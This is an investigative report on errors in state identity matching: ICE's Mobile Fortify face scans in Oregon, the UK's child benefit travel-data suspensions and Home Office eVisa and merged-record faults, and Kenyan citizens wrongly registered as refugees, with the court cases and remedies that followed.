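WIRED reviewed records showing that the department approved the app after dismantling its centralized privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. A court complaint published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) covers the withdrawal of the department's 2023 face recognition directive, which had barred officials from using a face match as the sole basis for an enforcement action.

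### Two wrong names for one woman

On October 30, 2025, ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers around Woodburn, Oregon. One was a woman originally from Mexico, identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. She challenged her detention the same day, and agents later had to explain under oath how they had chosen their targets.

According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, the team used a second app, Elite, which maps people with an "immigration nexus". This could mean any past contact with immigration authorities, even by someone who had since naturalized. According to testimony, Elite's leads were generally not accurate. Officers near an apartment complex looked up licence plates and followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving.

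During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her in Mobile Fortify. The app returned only a "similar person", and the officer was not sure whether it was her. A second search returned somebody else. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which draws on a CBP official's testimony, reports that the app gave two wrong names for a detained woman in Oregon. The two accounts appear to describe the same scans.

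Although one woman's case cannot show how often the app fails, it reveals a risk that a test of single searches misses. An officer who gets an unconvincing result can scan again, and each new photograph is another chance of a false match. An officer who has already detained someone also has a reason to keep scanning until a name appears.

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai concluded that the officers knew only that M-J-M-A- might resemble people already in the system. He wrote that nothing short of fingerprinting would have made them certain.

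ICE moved her to Tacoma, Washington, on the day of the arrest and had released her by November 3. Immigration lawyers reached only five of the people arrested in the raid. All five were released, and judges declared their detentions unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). The ability to challenge an arrest seems to have depended on a lawyer reaching the person in time.

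### A lead or a finding

404 Media reports that ICE has told lawmakers a Mobile Fortify result is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and should be trusted over a birth certificate. Just Futures Law similarly reports that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship if the app indicates otherwise. These are second-hand reports of what officials said, and agents' written instructions may be more cautious.

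CBP, which built the app, does not treat face recognition as definitive. EPIC (2025) and other groups explained in a letter to the department's chief privacy officer that CBP checks other sources, such as federal identity documents, when there is a problem with a match. Airport security officers do the same. Many police departments say they use face recognition only to generate leads, which officers must confirm by other means. The officers who testified in Oregon also treated the result as uncertain, despite what their agency had told Congress.

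ICE's reported position is both that the app has found the right person and that the person's record is correct. The accuracy of the match depends on the photograph, the gallery and the threshold, and audits of immigration databases have repeatedly found errors in the records. A birth certificate can expose either kind of error because it is independent of both the face search and the immigration file. An agent who ignores it is disregarding what is likely to be the person's best evidence.

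The base rate is another reason to avoid the word "definitive". In a hypothetical example, agents scan 1,000 people, 50 of whom have deportation orders. If the app finds 45 of those 50 but falsely matches 1% of the other 950 to somebody else's order, about one match in six is wrong.

### The case for scanning

An ICE email told officers to use Mobile Fortify to identify people they do not know. Some people carry no papers, and others give false names. Without a scan, an officer has to accept the answer, let the person go, or take them somewhere for fingerprinting. A scan is much faster, and it can also help citizens. Just Futures Law mentions reports in which the app indicated to agents that someone was an American citizen. Americans do not have to carry proof of citizenship, so a correct match could end a stop that would otherwise last hours.

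404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street* describes a video in which a Border Patrol agent, apparently in Chicago, asks a youth on a bicycle whether he has any ID. One of the two youths the agents stopped says he was born in the United States. If that is true, an accurate face search might clear him, but a false match would give the agent wrong information that the agent might trust over his word.

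The department has not argued its case in much detail. Asked about the technology in October 2025, it said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against the errors without figures on how many scans cleared people, led to arrests or proved wrong.

EPIC and its allies argue that ICE's use of face recognition in the street would be just as disturbing if it were 100% accurate, because of the amount of data agents could access. Other objections concern who is affected by the errors. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) say agents relied heavily on the app during the early 2026 operation in Minnesota and argue that its unequal racial effects often escape scrutiny. NIST's results make unequal error rates plausible, but they cannot establish the app's error rates in street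 stops.

### Letters, lawsuits and expansion

In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify and sent it questions about its policies. The EPIC coalition made the same demand in November. The scans continued after both letters.

Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges what it calls a "Biometric Scanning Policy", along with roving patrols and warrantless arrests. The plaintiffs argued that agents exceeded the department's legal powers by collecting face scans and fingerprints from people they had no reason to suspect. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had filed too late and had not shown standing, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (December 1, 2026). The plaintiffs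 have until February 1 to file again.

The Oregon lawsuit has gone further, but it concerns arrests, not the app. In February 2026 Kasubhai ordered agents in the state to stop making immigration arrests without a warrant unless they first decide that the particular person is likely to escape before they can get one (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*). The order does not require agents to confirm a face match. The government appealed in April. In June the judge let the case proceed on behalf of everyone arrested in Oregon without that assessment, and on November 2 he found that the government had consistently failed to follow his order, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

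The department has also been giving similar tools to local police. In November 2025, 404 Media reported on a version for officers whose agencies have agreed to help with immigration enforcement. After a scan, it displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Withholding the record protects the privacy of the person scanned, but prevents the officer from comparing the photographs or noticing a mismatch, such as a record that describes someone twenty years older.

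*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face. The Tracking Project says it is unclear how these agencies would train officers, whether anyone could audit the data, and whether a person could challenge a wrong match. By October, ICE was building a shared data layer to link its enforcement systems and had deployed 12 AI applications (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*).

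### What a stopped person can do

A person can contest a match during the stop only by persuading the agent using the app. Public descriptions of the app mention no requirement that the agent show her the stored photograph or name. Seeing them might be enough to expose a mistake, since she can tell whether the photograph is of her.

The similarity score would help her less. Just Futures Law does not list a score among the details an agent may see, and a raw score means little without the threshold, the gallery size and the false-match rate. She and the agent would both find it more useful to see a plain warning that the app has found a possible match, which the agent must confirm.

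A person stopped by agents can show a document, but ICE's reported position is that the agent may disregard even a birth certificate. Agents have dismissed Leonardo Garcia Venegas's genuine REAL ID as fake. The published accounts do not describe a reviewer whom the person could contact during the stop. European law generally requires two people to confirm a biometric identification, with exceptions for policing and migration.

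The best available check on a face match is a fingerprint scan, which the app already supports. Agents can capture fingerprints when the face search finds no match, but the app does not prompt them to do so after a false match, when a second test matters most. ICE could require fingerprints before agents act on any face match. This would catch many cases of mistaken identity, though a citizen whose prints are not in IDENT would get no result, which an agent might wrongly treat as suspicious. It would not help someone whose own record is wrong.

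A stop may continue to affect a person after release. The Department of Homeland Security keeps the photograph for 15 years, and some people have reported losing airport fast-track privileges soon after an agent scanned them. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from a lawsuit in Maine that show how information ICE holds on a person can feed into CBP's border screening. If an agent records a false match under someone's name, that person may first learn of it from a border officer who doesn't know its source.

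## Travel and immigration records in the United Kingdom

In autumn 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because airline passenger data suggested that they had moved abroad. About 14,400 turned out to be eligible. The data came from the Home Office, the ministry for immigration and borders. The ministry's files on immigrants also contain errors, and since the end of 2024 many immigrants have had no other proof of their status.

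### How a holiday looked like emigration

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC does not ask them to confirm any details until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can collect the money for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, and claimants who had moved abroad were among the main causes. HMRC originally estimated the loss from these claimants at £10 million to £30 million a year, according to the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

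To find these families, HMRC sends the Home Office each claimant's name, address, date of birth and National Insurance number, the British counterpart of a Social Security number. The Home Office checks these details against the passenger information that airlines submit before a flight, and reports anyone who seems to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. If it has a record of the outward flight but not the return, a claimant who took a five-day holiday eventually appears to have moved abroad.

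A return record can be missing for many reasons. A family that cancels at the last minute is already in the data and can appear to have left, as happened when a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. In 2025 the match covered only flights and missed people who came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. Many people in Northern Ireland return through Dublin and cross the open land border, as the mother in Belfast did. Some records were wrong. Simon Pilbrow, who lives in a town near Heathrow, flew from the airport to Vienna and back with his family in 2023. Two years later HMRC told him it had no record of his return, The Detail reported. The Home Office also collects data on people entering the UK, which could have shown that some of these families were home, but its data-sharing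 systems do not include this data.

### The pilot and the check that disappeared

HMRC tested the match between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 child benefit claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 names. After removing a few, for example because the claimant had died, experienced staff searched the payroll tax system, PAYE, for signs that the others were still working in the UK. This cleared 527 people, whom HMRC never contacted. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 while it investigated, and judged 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible. In its other child benefit checks, HMRC finds fraud or error in about half of the cases it opens. It calculated that a national programme would save about £14 for every £1 it cost.

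Because the sample was random, the pilot also gives a rough estimate of the travel data's accuracy. The data correctly identified about 1.1% of the claimants as ineligible and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. Even with that low error rate, 46% of the matches were wrong because so few claimants emigrate. The payroll check reduced that share to 39% before HMRC wrote to anyone.

At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy officials agreed to move the payroll check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the national rollout, but they were not available in time. It thought the check required too much judgement for the temporary workers who replaced them. HMRC had not put a single senior official in charge of the programme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change.

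The rollout also covered a longer period than the pilot, with the Home Office searching for absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after it had started sending letters. The longer period made it more likely that the match would flag parents for an absence that ended before their child's birth.

### Letters and deadlines

HMRC stopped the payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Its letter gave claimants one month to prove UK residence with return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while everyone else received a six-page letter. Claimants who did not reply in time lost the benefit, but they could ask HMRC to reconsider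 and then appeal. Officials had drawn an inference and left the claimant to disprove it, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income data to demand repayments from welfare recipients.

HMRC has stressed that staff approved each suspension, so it made no automated decisions, a distinction that matters in British law. But without the payroll check, those staff had little evidence beyond the match. HMRC realized in mid-October that it had a problem, yet in the week beginning October 20 it opened 5,240 enquiries, the highest weekly total of the rollout. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

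### What Parliament was told

In *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2025) told an MP on November 7 that the payroll check had been "inadvertently omitted". Twelve days later he said that HMRC had excluded it "in order to streamline the process". At a hearing in January 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, said that staff had deliberately moved the check but had not foreseen the effect (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The auditors later added that the shortage of experienced staff was a key reason. Marks's account fits the evidence best, and Tomlinson's first answer was misleading.

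The pilot figures given to Parliament were also too favourable. In the first answer, Tomlinson said that 933 of the pilot's 3,656 claimants had proved eligible, and that HMRC therefore expected most of the new suspensions to be correct. By April 2026 that number had risen to 1,411, which meant that HMRC had expanded a scheme in which 39% of suspensions were wrong, rather than the 26% implied by the minister's figures.

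HMRC also miscounted the families affected by the rollout. In December it told MPs that far more claimants were eligible than its records supported, because it had included cases that staff had screened out before opening an enquiry. Marks corrected the error in a March 2026 letter, which Beyond the Vote summarizes in *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

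| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025, as first reported | 3,673 | – | – |
| End of November 2025, as first reported | 14,994 | – | – |
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, as corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| July 27, 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The latest figures, from a letter that Marks (2026) sent to the committee on September 2, show that 61% of the suspensions in closed cases were wrong. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people under enquiry (90%) were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called the oversight an "egregious error" for a department that covers the whole of the UK.

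The missing payroll check explains only some of the errors. When HMRC ran a simplified version of the check in November, it restored 5,327 payments, just over a third of those it had wrongly stopped. Most of the other eligible families would probably have received a letter even if HMRC had kept the check.

Both final totals may include people who were misclassified. From late October, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, so a few of the 14,400 may not have been entitled to the money. The 9,300 ineligible claimants include people who never replied. HMRC had found 1,000 ineligible by the end of December, but the total reached 9,600 by the end of February as it closed the outstanding cases. Marks had told the committee that HMRC treated people who did not respond as having left the country. Not replying is stronger evidence here than it was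 among flagged voters in Texas, because a family is likely to notice when its payments stop, but it is not proof. After claimants asked for reconsideration, the number found ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July.

### The savings and the new procedure

HMRC's main argument for the match was that it would otherwise have to burden millions of families, nearly all of whom qualify, with regular requests to confirm their eligibility. Its assessment before the rollout correctly predicted that the match would affect fewer than 1% of recipients. It also predicted a small amount of extra paperwork for eligible families, but did not account for the effect of stopping payments before they had confirmed their eligibility. Some families told reporters of financial hardship and distress.

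The rollout did find many people who were not entitled to the benefit. HMRC puts the gross savings at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, but Marks wrote in September that savings would be lower than the government had estimated.

Marks apologized in a letter to the committee in November 2025. Hillier called HMRC "cavalier", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC backdated the payments it restored. It had finished 93% of the eligible claimants' cases by the end of December, which left about 1,000 families waiting into the new year. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC takes the low figure as a sign that the harm was limited, but people had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress.

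Since restarting the programme in March 2026, HMRC has let families keep their payments for at least a month while they answer. If a family does not reply, HMRC stops the money but gives them another month before making a decision. The payroll check comes first again, and the travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic of Ireland, and it asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

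By July 27, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under these rules and closed about 650, nearly half of them with a finding that the claimant was ineligible. More than half of the people in the closed cases had therefore still been eligible. That share may fall, because the first rollout showed that HMRC takes longer to close cases when people do not respond. More importantly, an eligible family that replies in time no longer loses any money. Marks now wants to search a longer period for absences, with safeguards against investigating absences from before the claim, an error that the unplanned extension to five years caused in 2025.

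### Windrush

Unlike most of the families HMRC wrongly flagged, members of the Windrush generation often could not prove their case with ordinary paperwork, because the state had never given them the right documents. They had come to Britain from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries, many of them as children, and are named after the *Empire Windrush*, a ship that brought several hundred passengers in 1948. The Immigration Act 1971 let those who had settled by 1973 remain, but the Home Office did not give them all papers or keep a full list of them. In 2010 it destroyed a collection of landing cards that could have helped some of them show when they arrived.

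Successive governments have maintained a regime known as the "hostile environment" or "compliant environment" since 2014, according to the High Court's *R BSC and Suarez v SSHD* (2026). Employers, landlords and public services have to check people's immigration status, so people who had lived lawfully in Britain for decades had to prove that their residence was lawful. Officials often expected several documents for each year of residence. Some people lost jobs, homes or medical care, and the Home Office detained or deported others. The government apologized in 2018 and later set up a compensation scheme.

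Wendy Williams, an inspector of police and fire services, examined the causes of the Windrush scandal in her *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020). She concluded that the harm was "foreseeable and avoidable", and that officials and ministers had forgotten the history of the people their policies would affect and had not listened to warnings. She also found that the Home Office had shown an institutional ignorance and thoughtlessness about race and the Windrush generation, consistent with some elements of the definition of institutional racism. Her 30 recommendations included teaching staff and the public this history and giving outsiders better ways to challenge the department.

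### Two people in one file

Immigrants who came to Britain more recently do have Home Office records, but these sometimes contain another person's details. The Home Office keeps the identities people submit with immigration applications in a database called the Person Centric Data Platform, and software links records that seem to belong to the same person. Caseworkers and border staff see the results through another system, Atlas, which had fully replaced the older casework database by November 2025, according to the Home Office's *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025).

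When the software links two people by mistake, their names, photographs, documents or fingerprints can end up in one file. Unlike the mistaken links in earlier cases, this error becomes part of the database that officials use to establish who someone is. Ministers have said that the fault is in the platform and not in Atlas, but a border officer using Atlas still sees the wrong person's details.

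In 2024 leaked documents showed that errors in a Home Office database might have affected more than 76,000 people, according to The Guardian's *More than 76,000 migrants affected by Home Office database fiasco*. That total seems to come from a tool that had flagged over 38,000 errors, each involving at least two people, as Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software* reported. The Home Office had denied that the problem was "systemic". In April 2024 Lord Sharpe, a Home Office minister, said in *Immigration* (2024) that the department had found about 46,000 records with an identity problem and fixed more than 13,000, leaving about 33,000.

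Another minister, Tom Pursglove (2024), was asked the next month how many people the fault affected. He replied in *Immigration* that it was about 0.02% of customer records. If 46,000 records are 0.02% of the total, the platform holds roughly 230 million, more than three times the UK population. Many must belong to past visitors and applicants who no longer need to prove anything to a British employer. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of the risk to an immigrant living in the country.

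The Guardian also reported that the Home Office knowingly made the merging problem worse in January 2024, when it changed how the database linked records. The change was meant to improve accuracy for several million people, but an internal document acknowledged a "small but important downside". A stricter matching rule merges fewer records belonging to different people but leaves more records of the same person unlinked. The change may have helped far more people than it harmed, but the Home Office needed a fast way to separate wrongly merged records before it went ahead.

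The Independent reported that the Home Office had merged the records of two women, a Canadian and a Russian. The Canadian's solicitor wrote to the department's eVisa team in late December 2024 and received an automatic reply promising an answer within ten working days. She also made a formal complaint, which had a limit of 20 working days. By March she had heard nothing about either. The Russian woman had difficulty re-entering Britain after Christmas. When she tried to explain the mix-up to border staff, they told her details of the Canadian's immigration history. The solicitor eventually got the records corrected with help from a charity.

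### When the database is the only proof

Errors like these matter more now that immigrants cannot use a physical card to prove their status. Millions of people's physical residence documents expired on December 31, 2024, and the Home Office replaced them with eVisas, which exist only online. An immigrant proves her right to work or rent by logging in to her account and generating a "share code", which the employer or landlord uses to look up her status.

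Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* reports that the eVisa system assembles a person's status from dozens of databases each time someone asks for it, rather than storing a fixed copy. An error in one database can therefore change what an employer sees without any official making a new decision about the person. In early 2026, several users found that an old application had reappeared as pending, which prevented them from updating their passport details.

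The best official figures came out in a court case. A Home Office official said that the public had submitted 116,011 eVisa enquiries between April and October 2025. The department found no error in 34,550 of them, but the other 81,461 (70%) concerned errors it had to address. It has issued more than 10 million eVisas, so the vast majority of people probably use them without trouble. But that many errors in seven months is still a lot when each may stop someone from taking a job or boarding a flight home. The figure also leaves out people who did not complain, or did not notice anything wrong before an employer or airline checked.

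The3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, estimates that there might have been as many as 940,000 errors between December 2020 and September 2025, according to Narita, one of its researchers. It calculated this by comparing reports to its website with two incidents for which the Home Office had disclosed the number of affected records. The estimate is very uncertain because the share of people who report a problem could easily differ from one fault to another. The Home Office could settle the matter by publishing its own data. It told the group that it would begin to do so in spring 2026, but had not when Computer Weekly reported on the delay.

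### Getting a record corrected

Someone with a faulty eVisa can report it through an online form or call the Home Office's helpline, which took 41,000 calls in November 2025. If that fails, they can make a formal complaint or go to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. After one man's account had shown an expired student visa and the wrong passport details for almost half a year, the regulator ruled that the Home Office had broken data protection law.

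The regulator has been slower to look at the system as a whole. Nineteen organizations asked it to investigate in November 2025, and several months later it was still assessing their letter. It could not say how many complaints it had received about eVisas because it did not record them separately and would have had to search hundreds of cases by hand.

Two people affected by errors asked the High Court to make the Home Office offer another form of proof. Their lawyers argued that the policy was irrational and that the home secretary had unlawfully restricted her own discretion by refusing to consider alternatives. The court dismissed the case on March 30, 2026. According to Computer Weekly, it ruled that the regulations let the home secretary issue only digital documents, although people could legitimately disagree about whether there should be a backup. The judge accepted that the system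 had caused many people real hardship through no fault of their own. *More news items and new guides* from housing-rights.info reports that he found the policy rational because the department was working to improve it.

A court decides only whether a policy of issuing no backup proof of immigration status is lawful, and ministers could still decide that a backup is worthwhile. Even a temporary letter confirming someone's status would let them start a job while staff corrected the database. However, a backup would bring back some of the problems of paper documents, since an employer might accept a letter after the Home Office had cancelled the holder's visa.

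Another High Court ruling in 2026 partly concerned an older kind of flag, the "stop markers" that Border Force uses to alert its officers to particular travellers. Officials detained Rosina Davis, a Ghanaian with permission to live in Britain for a limited period, when she returned through Heathrow in August 2023. She challenged the detention on six grounds and won on two, according to Solicitors Journal's *Rosina Davis v SSHD*. The judge upheld the policy on markers but found that the Home Office had failed to follow its own procedure for correcting them and had breached its legal duty to consider the effect of its policies on equality.

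## Kenyan citizens recorded as refugees

In north-eastern Kenya, officials refused identity cards to Kenyan citizens because their files listed them as refugees. Fingerprint software had linked these people to their own files, whereas the Home Office's software sometimes put two people in one file. Most of the Kenyans affected are ethnic Somalis, a minority in the country. Kenyans call the problem double registration.

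### From a drought to a refugee record

Kenya opened the Dadaab camps, near the border with Somalia, in 1991 for people fleeing the Somali civil war. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, registered arrivals on the government's behalf. Severe droughts struck the region in the 1990s and 2000s, and the camps offered food, clinics and schools that nearby villages often lacked. Some Kenyan families went to the camps and registered as refugees.

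Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 16 Kenyan Somalis who could not get identity cards. All said a parent, another relative or a family friend had taken them to a refugee camp. Two were under three years old at the time, and four stayed only a few hours or days to get food. One man was eight when his parents took him because their 50 cows had died.

Some adults also registered as refugees because they hoped that UNHCR would resettle them abroad. Relatives or neighbours sometimes added other people's children to their households to get larger rations, according to a 2026 investigation by The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. Some Kenyan women married refugees and had children who were citizens by birth, but the camps registered these children as refugees, Forced Migration Review notes.

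Farrah Budhul Uleh, a Kenyan who uses a wheelchair, registered his family at Dadaab in May 2009. He had held a Kenyan identity card since 1988, but he hid it and told the clerk that the family had fled fighting in southern Somalia, where he had never been. UNHCR recorded his story and took photographs and fingerprints of the family, including his 14-year-old son, Masud.

### A correct match to a false label

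Kenyans have to apply for a national identity card when they turn 18. According to Human Rights Watch, officials compare each applicant's fingerprints and personal details with the list of registered refugees and reject anyone who appears on it. Masud Uleh applied twice in 2018, and officials turned him down both times.

It is unclear when this check began. Human Rights Watch says UNHCR opened its registration system to the government in 2016, but Citizenship Rights in Africa's *Biometric purgatory* (2021), the summary of a report by the Kenyan legal rights group Haki na Sheria, dates the sharing to 2012. The government did not answer The Elephant's questions about whether it compares the two sets of records, but in court its refugee commissioner acknowledged the double registrations and said officials were cleaning up both databases.

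These fingerprint matches were correct. Masud Uleh's prints matched those UNHCR had taken from him at Dadaab, but the attached record wrongly described him as a Somali refugee. Mobile Fortify can make a different kind of error, matching a person to a lookalike's record. In Uleh's case, a more accurate scanner would have found the same record, and a more thorough search would have led officials to reject more citizens.

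The officials wrongly inferred from his refugee registration that he was not Kenyan. Testing that inference required evidence from outside the refugee database, such as his parents' identity cards, his birth certificate or the word of a local chief who knew the family.

Checking fingerprints against the national register at the camp would have identified some of the adults as Kenyan. Uleh's prints, for example, should already have been in the register. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch in 2009 that it was comparing refugees' fingerprints with the register, but it told The Elephant that no such comparison took place during registration. The check would have missed most of the children, because Kenyans do not normally join the register until they turn 18.

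### How many people

The usual estimate of the number of Kenyan citizens recorded as refugees is 40,000. Haki na Sheria used this figure in its 2021 report, and Human Rights Watch and the government have since adopted it, but none of them explains where it came from. It is plausible, since a 2008 UNHCR report quoted by The Elephant said that one project had already identified more than 10,000 Kenyans in Dadaab and that removing them from the register would take a few more months.

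Kenya had 835,836 registered refugees and asylum seekers at the end of 2025, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026). Even if all 40,000 citizens recorded as refugees were still among them, the refugee label would be right for about 95% of them. It is probably wrong much more often among people who apply for a national identity card, because the law requires citizens to apply and gives refugees no right to the card.

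### Life without the card

Employers, colleges, banks, phone companies and police at roadside checkpoints ask for the national identity card. Everyone Human Rights Watch interviewed was unable to work legally. One man earned a teaching degree in 2018 but could find only low-paid private tutoring, while many of his classmates had become head teachers.

Some lost educational opportunities. A 25-year-old woman said her school had barred her from her final exams. A man who had been top of his class turned down a full engineering scholarship in Turkey because he could not get a passport. Another completed a course at a Nairobi college but has never formally graduated, because he needed a national identity card to hire the gown.

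Without the card, people cannot open a bank account or buy the SIM card they need for M-Pesa, the mobile money service that most Kenyans use. One woman, her family's only earner, gave all her wages to her sick husband because he had an account. Their marriage was unregistered, so she expected to lose access to the money if he died.

Travel was also risky. In May 2021 police stopped a man and a woman who were travelling to Nairobi to tell members of parliament about double registration, and held them overnight. Lawyers secured their release by having their local chiefs confirm that they were Kenyan. Police then detained the woman again on her way to collect her chief's letter. Alaso Shale Ibrahim, a grandmother, went to Dadaab in January 2024 to see her dying sister and was afraid to pass the checkpoints on the way home. She stayed there for three months until a relative paid bribes to get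 her back, according to Pulitzer Center's *Project Profile* (2026).

Haki na Sheria chose the people Human Rights Watch interviewed, so their accounts show how severe the harm can be but not how common each kind is. The false label can also create new errors. In one account, a man without a card could not appear on his children's birth certificates, so his brother registered both children as his own, an error that correcting the father's record will not fix.

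### Vetting

UNHCR offers no procedure for people to have their profiles removed, according to Human Rights Watch, and Kenyan registration law has no provision for citizens in the refugee database. The government set up vetting committees to decide which people in the database were Kenyan. An attempt in 2015 achieved little, and a larger one began in late 2019.

The committees cleared 14,762 people in Garissa County, according to court papers from Haki na Sheria and its fellow petitioners. The papers give two totals for neighbouring Wajir, 4,952 and 4,592. Clearance did not lead to an identity card. Sahal Abdi Amin, whose uncle had registered him as a refugee when he was eight, received a clearance letter in August 2020 but was still in the refugee database in January 2025.

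In January 2022 the government agreed to issue cards to about 14,000 people in Garissa. In August 2023 it authorized local security committees to vet more people, Kenya News Agency reported. A later round of vetting covered nine counties and used panels of local administrators, intelligence officers, registration officials and elders, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *State resumes vetting exercise for double registered persons*.

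Petitioners complained that committees demanded the birth certificates and identity cards of applicants' grandparents, in a region where many people have never had such papers. Ali Noor's application failed in 2019 because the national fingerprint system listed him as having "deformed fingers". He got his card in 2025.

People's existing cards could become invalid without warning. When Uleh went to a government service centre in October 2023 to replace his lost card, an official told him that it was no longer valid because his fingerprints were in the refugee database. The Elephant found that some people pretended to have lost their cards because that was the only way to learn whether they were in the database. Another man asked officials in 2019 and was told he was not in it, but he discovered a year later that he was.

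### The court case

Haki na Sheria and three people without identity cards sued the government and UNHCR in August 2021. The state's lawyers replied that the petitioners had caused their own trouble. They argued that registering as a refugee under false pretences is a crime, and that the petitioners had therefore come to court with "unclean hands". They also argued that officials needed time to vet people properly.

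The lawyers also had a precedent in the High Court of Kenya's *Abdikadir Salat Gedi v Principal Registrar of Persons & another* (2014). According to the *Citizenship and Nationality Rights Case Digest*, the judge refused to make officials register a man as a citizen while he was legally designated a refugee. This put people like him in a circular position, because they were disputing that designation.

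On January 21, 2025, Judge John Onyiego of the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General*. He accepted that people had lied to get into the camps but blamed the government for failing to provide food, water and health care. He held that citizenship by birth is a right that nobody loses by registering as a refugee. He also found that the authorities had breached the constitutional right to prompt and fair administrative action, because they had never explained why people with clearance letters were still in the database.

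The judge ordered the authorities to remove from the refugee records, within 60 days (by about March 22, 2025), everyone whom a committee had already cleared. He refused to declare the others citizens because nobody had yet examined their claims. For them, he ordered the government to have committees in place within 60 days, start vetting within six months and then report to the court. He set no deadline for finishing the vetting, so people who had not yet seen a committee still had no date by which their claims had to be decided.

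The claim against UNHCR failed. The petitioners argued that it had passed their data to the government without their informed consent, but the judge found that they had not proved a specific breach. UNHCR, which has legal immunity, took no part in the case. It told The Elephant that it explains to refugees, in a language they understand, who it may share their data with, but the people The Elephant interviewed said nobody had told them this.

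### What has happened since the ruling

Haki na Sheria told The Elephant in January 2026 that the government had missed the 60-day deadline for vetting. Small-scale vetting began in October 2025 in Dadaab and the Masalani area, but not in Wajir, Nairobi or other places where many of those affected live. Officials announced the vetting publicly but did not contact people individually. Haki na Sheria had no figures on how many people the government had removed from the database.

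IPS's *Stateless at Home* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the refugee commissioner, Mercy Mwasaru, said the government had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and still had 26,000 to go. The 14,000 is about the number for whom the government had approved cards four years earlier, and more than 5,000 below the total that the petitioners said committees had cleared by 2021. Either the commissioner's figure was out of date or thousands of people with clearance were still waiting. UNHCR says it has helped to remove at least 12,000 Kenyans from refugee records, a figure that probably overlaps with hers.

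On the evidence up to mid-2026, the government has obeyed the ruling only in part. Many of those vetted in 2024 received cards in 2025, including Uleh in August. But Adan Gure, who told IPS that he passed vetting in 2020 and that officials promised him a card within three months, still had none in April 2026. UNHCR also reports that the government closed about 38,000 refugee records during data checks in December 2025. That is close to the estimated number of affected citizens, but UNHCR does not link the two, and such checks also remove people who have left the country or died.

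A refugee record removed in Kenya may still exist elsewhere. UNHCR shares the biometric data of refugees it proposes for resettlement in the United States with the Department of Homeland Security. The department stores the data in IDENT, the database ICE uses for its detainers. A Kenyan who once sought resettlement in the United States could therefore still be listed as a Somali refugee in US records.

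### Was an open-ended refusal needed to stop fraud?

The government has reason to vet applicants, because a Somali refugee who wants a Kenyan card could claim to be a citizen who registered during a drought, and the fingerprint match would look the same as a citizen's. A card gives its holder access to a passport, a vote and land, and it is hard to take back. Officials have been particularly worried about this since the Somali militant group Al-Shabaab attacked Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall in 2013. Mwasaru told IPS that vetting is slow because intelligence officers have to take part to prevent fraud.

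These are good reasons to investigate a match, but they don't explain why people waited for years after intelligence officers had finished their work and a committee had cleared them. Delay can also make fraud harder to detect, because evidence for or against an applicant often comes from parents, chiefs and elders, who may die before anyone questions them.

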